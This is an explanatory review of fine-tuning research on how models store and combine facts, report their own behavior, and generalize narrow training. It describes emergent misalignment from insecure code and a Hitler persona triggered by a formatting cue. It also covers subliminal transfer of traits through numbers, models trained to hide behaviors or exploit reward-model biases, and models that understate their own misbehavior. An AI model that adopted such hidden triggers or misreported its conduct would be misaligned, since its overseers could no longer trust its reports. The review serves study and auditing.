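Completing a training sentence is a weaker test than answering a question. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model learned to predict the facts in invented biographies with over 99% accuracy. But after it was fine-tuned to answer questions about half of the people, it got every question about the other half wrong. Rewording the biographies in pretraining helped, just as rewording the chatbot descriptions had. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) describes how fine-tuning on little-known facts can also make a fact inaccessible, by teaching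 a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic answer even when its weights encode the right one.

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied which layers of OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, hold a new fact. They taught it 20 facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked what language people speak in John Doe's city, so the model needed the new fact for the first step of the reasoning. In a second version, they taught it who the mayor of a city was and asked about the mayor of the city that contains a certain landmark, which requires the new fact for the last step.

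They looked for parts of the network with three roles: those that store the new fact, earlier parts that turn the question into a request for it, and later parts that turn the result into an answer. If R is the log-probability of the correct answer in the original model, then two of their scores for a component C are

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R, \qquad D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R$$

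The first score, I, measures how much the answer improves when only C gets its fine-tuned weights W′. An improvement indicates that C stores the fact. For the second score, D, C keeps its old weights W but receives the input z′ that it would get if the layers before it had their fine-tuned weights. C applies its usual computation f to z′ to produce the output y. If the answer improves, C must be processing the new fact, not storing it. The score for the earlier parts measures how much more the model depends on C's output once the later layers have their fine-tuned weights.

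The scores suggested that the model looks up John Doe's city in the early and middle layers as it processes his name, and looks up the language in the late layers at the end of the question. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which copies selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original, also found that models can retrieve newly learned facts in two places, at the name and at the final token.

Feng and colleagues approximated these scores, so they also ran a more direct test. They froze some layers, trained the rest on the new facts, and measured the correct answer's rank among 20 options. A rank of 0 is perfect, and guessing gives about 9.5.

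| Frozen layers | New fact, asked directly | Language in John Doe's city | Mayor of the landmark's city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

Every version of the model recalled the new facts perfectly, but freezing part of the network ruined one kind of inference and not the other. The inference failed because of which layers the training had changed. A researcher with a closed model would see only correct recall and a missing inference, and might wrongly conclude that models can't combine facts of that kind.

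However, the layers in which facts are stored can't easily explain the two-hop failures. Balesni and colleagues tried to put the facts in the right order by training Llama on the first facts in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts in layers 12 to 24, but the model still couldn't combine them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in OLMo the facts for the second step had to be in the last eight layers, which this training didn't change when it taught those facts. But Llama also failed after ordinary fine-tuning, which, at least in OLMo, puts new facts in both early and late layers.

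A model can't use a fact, even one stored in the right place, unless it has also learned the step that comes next. Feng and colleagues paired each city with an animal and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". If OLMo learned the facts before the implications, or learned both together, it could later work out the implications of facts about new people. If it learned the implications first, it did much worse, even though it had learned every training sentence. The researchers think a model learns to use stored facts only when it is trained on the implications of facts it already knows.

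To find out what the later training had added, they took the change in weights from learning the implications and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals that matched the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When they instead transferred the change from a model that had learned only the implications, the rank was 8.38. Most of what they transferred therefore worked as a rule from city to animal, although it also carried over some memorized sentences. This is much better evidence for a shared internal cause than any set of matching answers, but it required access to the weights.

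How a model represents a fact may matter as much as where it does so. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) assigned each continent a random animal and fine-tuned models to match some places with the right animal, without stating the rule. A model that learns "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich, since both are in Europe. They did the same with 70 kinds of fact in eleven open models. The better a linear probe could read the original answers from a model's activations before fine-tuning, the better the new pairings generalized, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The probe predicted generalization better than the model's ability to recall the original facts did.

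The study did not change how the models represented the facts, so it does not prove that the linear form caused the better generalization. But it gives reason to expect that a closed model may recall two facts equally well and still be better at drawing further inferences from one than from the other.

The learning rate is a more ordinary reason for failure, and customers can partly investigate it. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo learned the facts about equally well at two learning rates but drew the implications much better at the lower one. Other open models needed different rates. When Berglund and colleagues tested the reversal curse on the smallest GPT-3 model, they tried 20 combinations of batch size and learning-rate multiplier, and accuracy in the reversed direction stayed near zero in all 20.

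## Models describing the behavior they were trained on

In the chatbot experiments, a model learned a description of a behavior and then had to behave that way. Other researchers do the reverse. They fine-tune a model on examples of a behavior without naming it, then ask the model in a new conversation how it behaves. The model's answer, called a self-report, is another way to test whether it has learned the behavior, which is the hidden value here. Many researchers also hope that self-reports could be reliable enough for people to learn about a model's internals by asking it.

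Betley, Bao and colleagues introduced the design in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), using risky choices, insecure code and a word-guessing game. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues report that models fine-tuned to seek or avoid risk could describe this tendency fairly accurately, although the prompt didn't hint at it and no training example stated it. Song, Mahowald and Hu report in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that models trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure.

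Self-reports like these contain very little information. A model trained on risky choices only has to pick "risk-seeking" over "risk-averse", and pretraining may have taught it which label goes with such choices. Song and colleagues suggest something similar for insecure code, since pretraining text may already associate such code with admissions of writing dangerous code. Plunkett and colleagues also say that training a model to take risks may simply have trained it to call itself risk-seeking. In each case the model has learned something about its behavior, which is enough to support the information claim. The shared-cause claim needs more evidence, and researchers have since looked for a common cause in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites evidence that a single vector in these models' activations can capture the self-reports.

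### Preferences drawn at random

Plunkett and colleagues wanted models to report something they couldn't guess. They gave 100 characters one kind of decision each, so that Macbeth chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ in the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights ω at random between −100 and 100. The character takes whichever option o has the higher score

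$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

where o_i is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. If Macbeth's weight is −80 for ceiling height and +10 for floor area, he will take a small condo with low ceilings over a large one with high ceilings, other things being equal. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. The weights themselves appeared nowhere in the file.

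A model might not learn the weights exactly, so Plunkett and colleagues first measured the ones it had learned. They had each model make 50 new choices for every character and used logistic regression to estimate how much each attribute counted. The learned weights correlated with the original ones at r = .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, without letting them state a decision. These reports correlated with the learned weights at .54 and .50, respectively. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, a report with that correlation has the correct sign about two times in three. The reports therefore reflected the models' preferences, but only roughly.

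Common sense can't explain the accuracy of these reports. The weights were random, so a model that assumed Macbeth liked high ceilings, as most people do, would be right only half the time. But a model that had only partly learned the weights would still make some choices by common sense, and a common-sense report would match those. The researchers therefore asked the original models the same questions, and the answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' learned weights at only .10 and −.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't infer their preferences from their own choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

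Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on accurate reports for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The best result the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about .80. With 100 characters who had not appeared in the choice data, the training raised the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the weights for these characters were not random. Common sense about which cereal Jean Valjean would like, for example, can shape both the choice and the report.

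These experiments support the information claim well, since the models learned hundreds of arbitrary numbers and could both use and roughly state them. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models used introspection to state them. Fine-tuning on the choices may have had the side effect of teaching the models to give accurate reports. The prompts also tell the model to imagine that it is Macbeth, so it may have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings as a fact about someone else, much as GPT-3.5 learned that City 50337 is Paris.

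Comparing the reports with both the original and the learned weights would test the shared-cause claim. If one variable produced both the choices and the reports, the reports should follow the learned weights wherever the two sets of weights differ, much as in the rescored coin experiments. But the researchers suspect that the learned weights deviate toward common-sense preferences, and the reports could deviate the same way without a shared variable.

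### Predicting one's own answers

Anyone with the training file could estimate Macbeth's weights by regression, so a model that reports them doesn't necessarily know anything outsiders can't find out. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested for knowledge that outsiders lack, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people feel in themselves but have to infer in others. *Looking Inward* defines a model as knowing a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not.

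Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, a question might ask what the second character of the model's answer would be if someone asked it to continue a list of animals. The researchers got the true answer by running the model on the list in a separate conversation. They then tested the models on new kinds of prompt. The models had to answer without writing anything first. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

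They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior, and compared how well each predicted the first model. Llama predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting itself.

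Binder and colleagues also came close to intervening on the model itself, which is rare in research on closed models. They took the GPT-4o copy that had learned to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to other prompts, but the new training included no questions about its own behavior. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorized facts about its old behavior, its predictions would not have shifted this way. The result is some evidence that the answers and predictions share a cause, although fine-tuning can alter many parts of a network at once and might have changed the two separately.

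Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given a sentence that begins "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out in its middle layers that it would continue with "Fuji", then extract the second letter in later layers. This inference takes two steps with nothing written down, like the ones that models failed when both facts were newly taught. The model may succeed here because the first step is ordinary next-word prediction. Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character, since those depend on text too long to compute in a single pass.

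If the models do this by self-simulation, their success shows only that a model's likely answer is available internally while it answers a question about that answer, not that the model knows why it would answer that way. Plunkett and colleagues therefore call self-simulation a very limited kind of introspection. It also has little practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a prompt can just run the model on that prompt.

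### Stricter comparisons

Song and colleagues raise another problem with the comparison. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and in how they generalize, so each may predict itself better than the other model does simply because it resembles itself more. Binder and colleagues ran the comparison in both directions, which rules out one model being the better predictor overall. It doesn't rule out this explanation, because the resemblance helps both models.

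A fairer opponent would be a near-copy of the model. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers with which training started. For two sentences S₁ and S₂, one grammatical and one not, a model's actual preference is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

which researchers can compute for an open model. They also asked each model in words which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it favored one answer. If a model can introspect, its stated preference should match its own probabilities better than it matches those of a near-copy. It did not, either for grammar or for a simpler task about which word comes next. The correlation between stated and actual preferences in the grammar task never exceeded .25, even within one model. These models had no training in self-prediction, however, and Song and colleagues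 allow that larger closed models might do better.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They compare applying a weaker definition to showing someone a thermometer and asking whether they have a fever. A correct answer would not show that the person had sensed the fever.

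Song and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. An earlier study had reported that a model could tell whether its temperature was high or low after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its text. But temperature is a poor test of privileged access, because software normally applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so there may be no internal state for the model to report.

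Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add a second requirement. A report must depend on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal, and it must also come from a representation *about* those states. They point out that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number crossed a threshold would produce accurate reports without any self-monitoring.

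Some published results failed even the first requirement when Singh and colleagues checked them. In one design, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some labeled examples and ask it to label more. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on the input words alone, and these did as well as the models. An Anthropic experiment, in which researchers alter a model's activations and ask whether it notices, meets the first requirement because the input doesn't reveal the change. But a model could pass this test by noticing only that something is unusual. To check, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which could detect real interventions, often reported an intervention in these trials too. They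 still couldn't distinguish the two cases when the answer options included both.

These objections apply less to the random weights, because nothing in the prompt reveals them. Singh and colleagues say that study controls well against guessing from the input, but note that the models' reports may come from stored knowledge about themselves rather than from monitoring their ongoing computation. They also accept that self-simulation meets the first requirement but not the second.

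### How often a model would misbehave

In the studies by Betley and Plunkett, the researchers had just trained the behavior into the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked about behavior models already had, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects, or lying under pressure. They measured how often each model behaved in these ways in various situations, then asked it to predict those rates. Their study covers nine evaluations and twelve model setups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning.

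When the models had only a description of each situation, their predictions correlated with their behavior at just +0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to +0.24. Their predictions of what capable AI agents in general would do on those questions matched their own behavior slightly better, at +0.28. The average of other models' predictions about *themselves* was a better predictor of a model's behavior, at +0.35. A model's answers correlated with its own behavior at +0.27 and with other models' behavior at +0.25. The predictions therefore seemed to reflect a moderately good theory of AI assistants and hardly any knowledge specific to the model making them.

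This could happen if there were little to know, because all the models behaved alike. To check, the researchers calculated how much of a model's behavior the average of the other models left unexplained:

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The result was about 0.04 for an evaluation of which subjects models find difficult, where self-knowledge could hardly help, but up to about 0.97 for some evaluations of AI agents, where it could help a lot.

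Denial is part of the reason direct questions did poorly. Models often claimed they would never give in to pushback, and a constant answer scored zero because it can't predict which situations are worse. On harmful behaviors, they put their own rate an average of 0.15 below the rate for AI agents in general. But denial doesn't explain the whole result. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past behavior, the correlation was +0.19, compared with +0.28 for a separate model given the same record.

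### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the model reports | Trained to report? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | random weights from fine-tuning | no, then yes | same model before fine-tuning | r = .54 and .50 untrained, against .10 and −.01 |
| Binder and colleagues | a property of one answer | yes | a different model trained on the same behavior | 48.5% against 31.8% for Llama |
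| Song and colleagues | its own sentence probabilities | no | near-copies of the model | no advantage |
| Blandfort and Pawar | how often it does something | no | same question about AI agents in general | r = +0.24 against +0.28 |

The studies test different things, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Blandfort and Pawar tested this explanation directly by repeating Binder's training on four open models. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% at predicting single answers, but its predictions of how often it does something barely improved, from +0.18 to +0.19. The other three models showed much the same pattern, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other. They also trained models directly on how often the models behaved in certain ways. This improved predictions on the kinds of question used in training but also changed the behavior, so a model could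 end up partly describing how it behaved before the training.

They hypothesize an explanation based on the model's representations. A model's answer to a prompt exists in its activations while it processes that prompt, so training only has to connect this information to the output. But the rate at which the model behaves a certain way across many situations may not exist in any one set of activations. The rate would result from the model's behavior in each situation, without the model representing the number internally.

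The random weights may not contradict this, even though they also govern behavior across many situations. A model needs something like Macbeth's weight for ceiling height every time it chooses a condo for him, but it never needs to know how often it gives in to users. The weights could therefore be present in the activations during each choice, and a question that names Macbeth and the five attributes might reactivate them. This would explain why reports about the weights improved for characters left out of the report training, while training on rates transferred so little, but confirming it would require an open model.

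The conclusions also depend on which models are compared. Plunkett and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the originals, which shows that the models learned the weights from the choices but not that they have special access to themselves. Binder and colleagues tested for special access by comparing a model with a different one, and Song and colleagues by comparing it with near-copies. Nobody has yet combined the two approaches by training a near-copy to predict the first model's answers, so resemblance could still explain at least part of Binder's result.

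Models don't seem to need training in self-prediction to have an advantage at it. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, models without this training predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021). Their comparison has the same weakness as Binder's, because the other models came from different families or differed in size.

### Self-report with and without an adapter

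A model that fails to describe its behavior may still have the information. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to bring it out through training. They made hundreds of fine-tuned copies of one open model, each with a known behavior, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single additional LoRA, the introspection adapter, to make every copy describe its own behavior. If M is the original model, Δᵢ the frozen change that gives copy i its behavior bᵢ, and A the adapter, training minimizes

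$$-\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(b_i \mid x)$$

averaged over the copies and over general questions x, such as whether the model has any unusual habits. The adapter is the same for every copy. When it produces the right description for a new copy with a new behavior, the information that distinguishes this copy from the others must therefore come from Δᵢ.

Without the adapter, Qwen3 models of 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters described their behavior correctly less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better. With it, accuracy rose from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for the largest. The low scores without the adapter are therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't learned its behavior in a form that can be put into words. The questions may also help explain why these scores are lower than Plunkett's. Asking about Macbeth, condos and ceilings tells the model which behavior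 to describe, while "do you have any unusual habits?" leaves it to find the behavior on its own.

The adapter also worked on models trained to hide what they do. On AuditBench, a set of 56 such models, an AI investigator given ten guesses per model identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their behavior correctly at least once.

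These results don't prove that a model already contains a description of itself without the adapter, because the adapter may be what turns a learned behavior into a description. Results on a model trained to exploit dozens of biases in a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) also suggest that the adapter has limits. That model reported 16 of 52 behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it, but even with the adapter it never mentioned the goal meant to connect them, which was to get high scores from the reward model. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report one behavior per model, so it may never have learned to identify a common goal. Or the model may have learned the behaviors separately and had no single goal to report.

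Customers of a fine-tuning API can't repeat the method, because the service trains one copy at a time and doesn't let them attach a shared adapter to many copies. They can only train the same copy again on reports, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and then check whether the second round changed the behavior they are asking about.

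## Narrow training that changes behavior elsewhere

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code leads it to call its code insecure, and can also change how it answers questions about gender roles, historical figures or making money. Researchers have inferred from this that models have general internal concepts, such as the character of the speaker, which narrow training can shift. In separate experiments, one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait, and researchers have inferred from this that the two models started from the same weights.

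### Insecure code and its stated purpose

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw. The user doesn't ask for the flaw, and the assistant doesn't mention it. Models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice on prompts unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

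How often emergent misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure is the better estimate, because the researchers picked the eight for showing interesting behavior. The effect has been replicated in GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the training and found that misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 points on 240 sentence completions of their own.

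Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the assistant answers the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gives the same insecure code as before, but the user requests it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned.

The flawed code alone does not explain the effect, even if pretraining text links such code to malicious authors, because the educational dataset contains the same code and did not have the same effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the educational models write insecure code about as often as the others, so they did pick up the habit. The datasets differ in what the replies imply about the assistant. An assistant that slips a flaw into an unsuspecting user's program betrays that user, while one that supplies a flawed example on request is helping. Betley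 and colleagues therefore suggested that the models generalize from the apparent intent behind the code.

However, the educational prompts also contain words that the other prompts lack, and training could have tied the harmful behavior to those words. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by adding a similar context to the usual questions, in which the user is preparing class materials and says the request is legitimate. Copies of GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this context and almost never without it. Copies trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers with or without it. So GPT-4.1 still learned some misalignment from the educational data, but showed it almost only when the prompt mentioned an innocent purpose. Copies of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the added context, so the original control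 holds up well on the model most closely associated with the effect.

This result does not hold for every model. Nadaf trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets and had another model judge 400 answers from each trained copy. The copies trained on unrequested flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational copies did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the user's stated purpose did not prevent misalignment in this smaller model.

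### How far the misalignment spreads

Misalignment from narrow training often appears only in some contexts, which suggests that the training doesn't simply turn a good assistant into a bad one. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when they asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make one in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

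Insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. The misaligned answers were worse than anything in the training data and concerned other subjects, so the models had learned something general, but a few good examples had taught them to show it only in certain contexts.

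The effect is also much less common in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them separately on insecure and secure code, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned from insecure code with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

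Because these models were open, Schreiber and Goldstein could save a copy every few training steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment became statistically detectable. This is some evidence against the idea that a model first infers a malicious author and then uses that inference to predict the code, because the misalignment should then appear as the model learns the task. But a small shift in character could have begun earlier and gone undetected.

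They also found that models deteriorated more if they were better aligned to begin with (r = −0.60), and they interpret emergent misalignment as the erosion of earlier alignment training. The correlation only modestly supports this interpretation, because a model that starts out badly aligned has less room to get worse.

### Hitler, old birds and sports teams

Training could damage a model's behavior in many ways that a judge would call misaligned, so a more specific change is better evidence that the model has adopted a character. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) looks for such changes. In one experiment, which Dubiński and colleagues describe, the training file contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for his favorite composer. The 90 questions shared an unusual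 formatting instruction.

With that formatting, GPT-4.1 said its name was "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Without the formatting, it behaved normally. Many people like Wagner, but few fit all 90 answers, so Hitler's identity is a hidden value much like the identity of City 50337. The result also supports the shared-cause claim better than insecure code does, because a single identity would account for both the name and the misaligned answers. However, associations from pretraining could also have led the model from the biographical answers to the name and the misaligned answers separately.

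In another experiment from the same paper, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds acted as if it came from the 19th century in general (summarized in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry, 2026). Old bird names are harmless, so the erosion of alignment training can't explain this. The model may have inferred a date and used it everywhere. More simply, training may have made old-fashioned words more likely, and once an answer began with such words, the rest would have followed in the same style. Questions with one-number answers, such as how many states the United States has, could help separate these explanations, because the answer has no earlier wording to follow.

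Terry tested a prediction of this kind himself, and it failed. He fine-tuned two copies of the open model Qwen2.5-32B, each on about a hundred examples that asked for the model's favorite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South, and the other learned to name teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, and asked both to rate nine political positions from 0 to 9.

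Both copies changed, mostly in the same way. Both supported the right to bear arms more than the original model did, and both supported abortion. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always answered 9. When Terry asked for reasons, they often contradicted themselves. For example, the Southern copy defended a rating of 1 by calling marriage equality a basic human right.

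Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original avoids, or may have become less coherent. A copy trained on favorite colors would have helped check this. The experiment used only one base model and a tiny training file, so it provides little evidence about whether the bird result is real. It does show the value of training on opposites, because if Terry had trained only the Southern copy, its support for gun rights would have looked like a successful prediction.

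### Several internal explanations

Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of explanation for emergent misalignment. In one, the model uses the training data to revise its representation of whoever wrote them, then applies that representation to every subject. In the other, training changes whatever parts of the network serve the narrow task, and some of those parts happen to affect unrelated behavior.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default character that influences all contexts and local characters for particular contexts. They fine-tuned two small open models on four habits, such as mentioning goblins, each under 15 system prompts. A habit spread more widely when the system prompt used in training had put the model in an internal state close to its default. Distance from the default correlated with how narrowly the habit spread, averaging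 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. This could explain why the same habit is sometimes general and sometimes tied to a cue, but measuring that distance requires access to the model's activations.

| Explanation | What training changes | Results that fit | Results that fit poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred author | the model's picture of who is speaking | the educational control in GPT-4o; the name "Hitler" | no benefit from the educational purpose in Qwen2.5-14B |
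| Side effects of the narrow task | parts of the network that also serve other behavior | similar political changes from opposite sports teams | different effects from identical code |
| Erosion | earlier alignment training | late onset; larger changes in better-aligned models | old bird names |
| Default and local characters | a shared default or one tied to a context | misalignment that depends on fish or coding cues | political changes that didn't match the region |

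These explanations are compatible. A model might infer that the author of insecure code is malicious while also losing some of its earlier training, and the evaluation questions would measure the combined effect.

Further behavioral tests could narrow the list. If the model infers what kind of author wrote the data, a fixed number of bad examples should have a larger effect when they cover several subjects, since an author who is reckless about medicine, money and sport is probably reckless in general. If the change in behavior elsewhere is only a side effect, dividing the examples among subjects might weaken it. Nadaf found that dividing them among four subjects increased misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B. Customers could run the same comparison through a fine-tuning API, but it wouldn't show whether the model represents the author as one variable or as many associations that usually change together.

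### Traits that pass through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in 2026. A teacher model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates lists of numbers or other data on a different subject. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then also tends to favor owls.

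In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the number experiment on open models because they could no longer fine-tune GPT-4.1. They gave each teacher its preference through a system prompt, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained students on 10,000 of the continuations. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt.

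Some effects in Qwen2.5-7B were very large. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely than the control to name those animals. Effects were weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, even though teacher and student were the same model in every case. For one animal, the panda, a classifier trained to tell the teacher's numbers from the control's did barely better than chance.

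Subliminal learning can transfer skills as well as preferences, and the training data can be text instead of numbers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to general instructions. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrased sentences as training data and found strong transfer for two of five animal preferences, weak transfer for two and no significant transfer for the last.

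### Why starting weights could matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. Its core is easy to derive for squared error. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ_T the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the network's outputs for an input x respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ_T. If the student takes one gradient step of size η toward the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

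$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]\Delta_T$$

and therefore

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. It points partly in the same direction unless the teacher's change had no effect on its outputs for these inputs. This holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. If one small gradient step made the teacher favor owls, then Δ_T is the direction that makes owl answers more likely, and training the student to copy the teacher's numbers moves it in that direction too.

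*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the first step near the shared starting point, while real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied later steps in a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The student copied only some of the teacher's extra outputs, which don't stand for any digit. Throughout training, the steps that copied the teacher stayed weakly aligned with the steps that would have taught the trait directly, and this alignment contributed to the transfer. The result is encouraging for the theory, but a digit classifier is far simpler than GPT-4.1.

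When teacher and student start from different weights, the gap between their outputs also reflects all their other differences, so the derivation no longer applies. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer in that case, because it gives only a sufficient condition. Inferring shared weights from transfer requires something closer to a necessary condition.

### From transfer to shared weights

Experiments at first seemed to show that traits pass only between models that share starting weights. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different base models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that only a network with the same starting weights can connect the odd patterns in the numbers to the same preference. If that were true, anyone with access to a fine-tuning API could learn something about how closed models are related. Suppose two closed models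 each picked up the other's favorite animal when fine-tuned on the other's numbers, while a third model neither passed its preference to them nor picked up theirs. A researcher could conclude, without seeing any weights, that the first two share starting weights that the third lacks.

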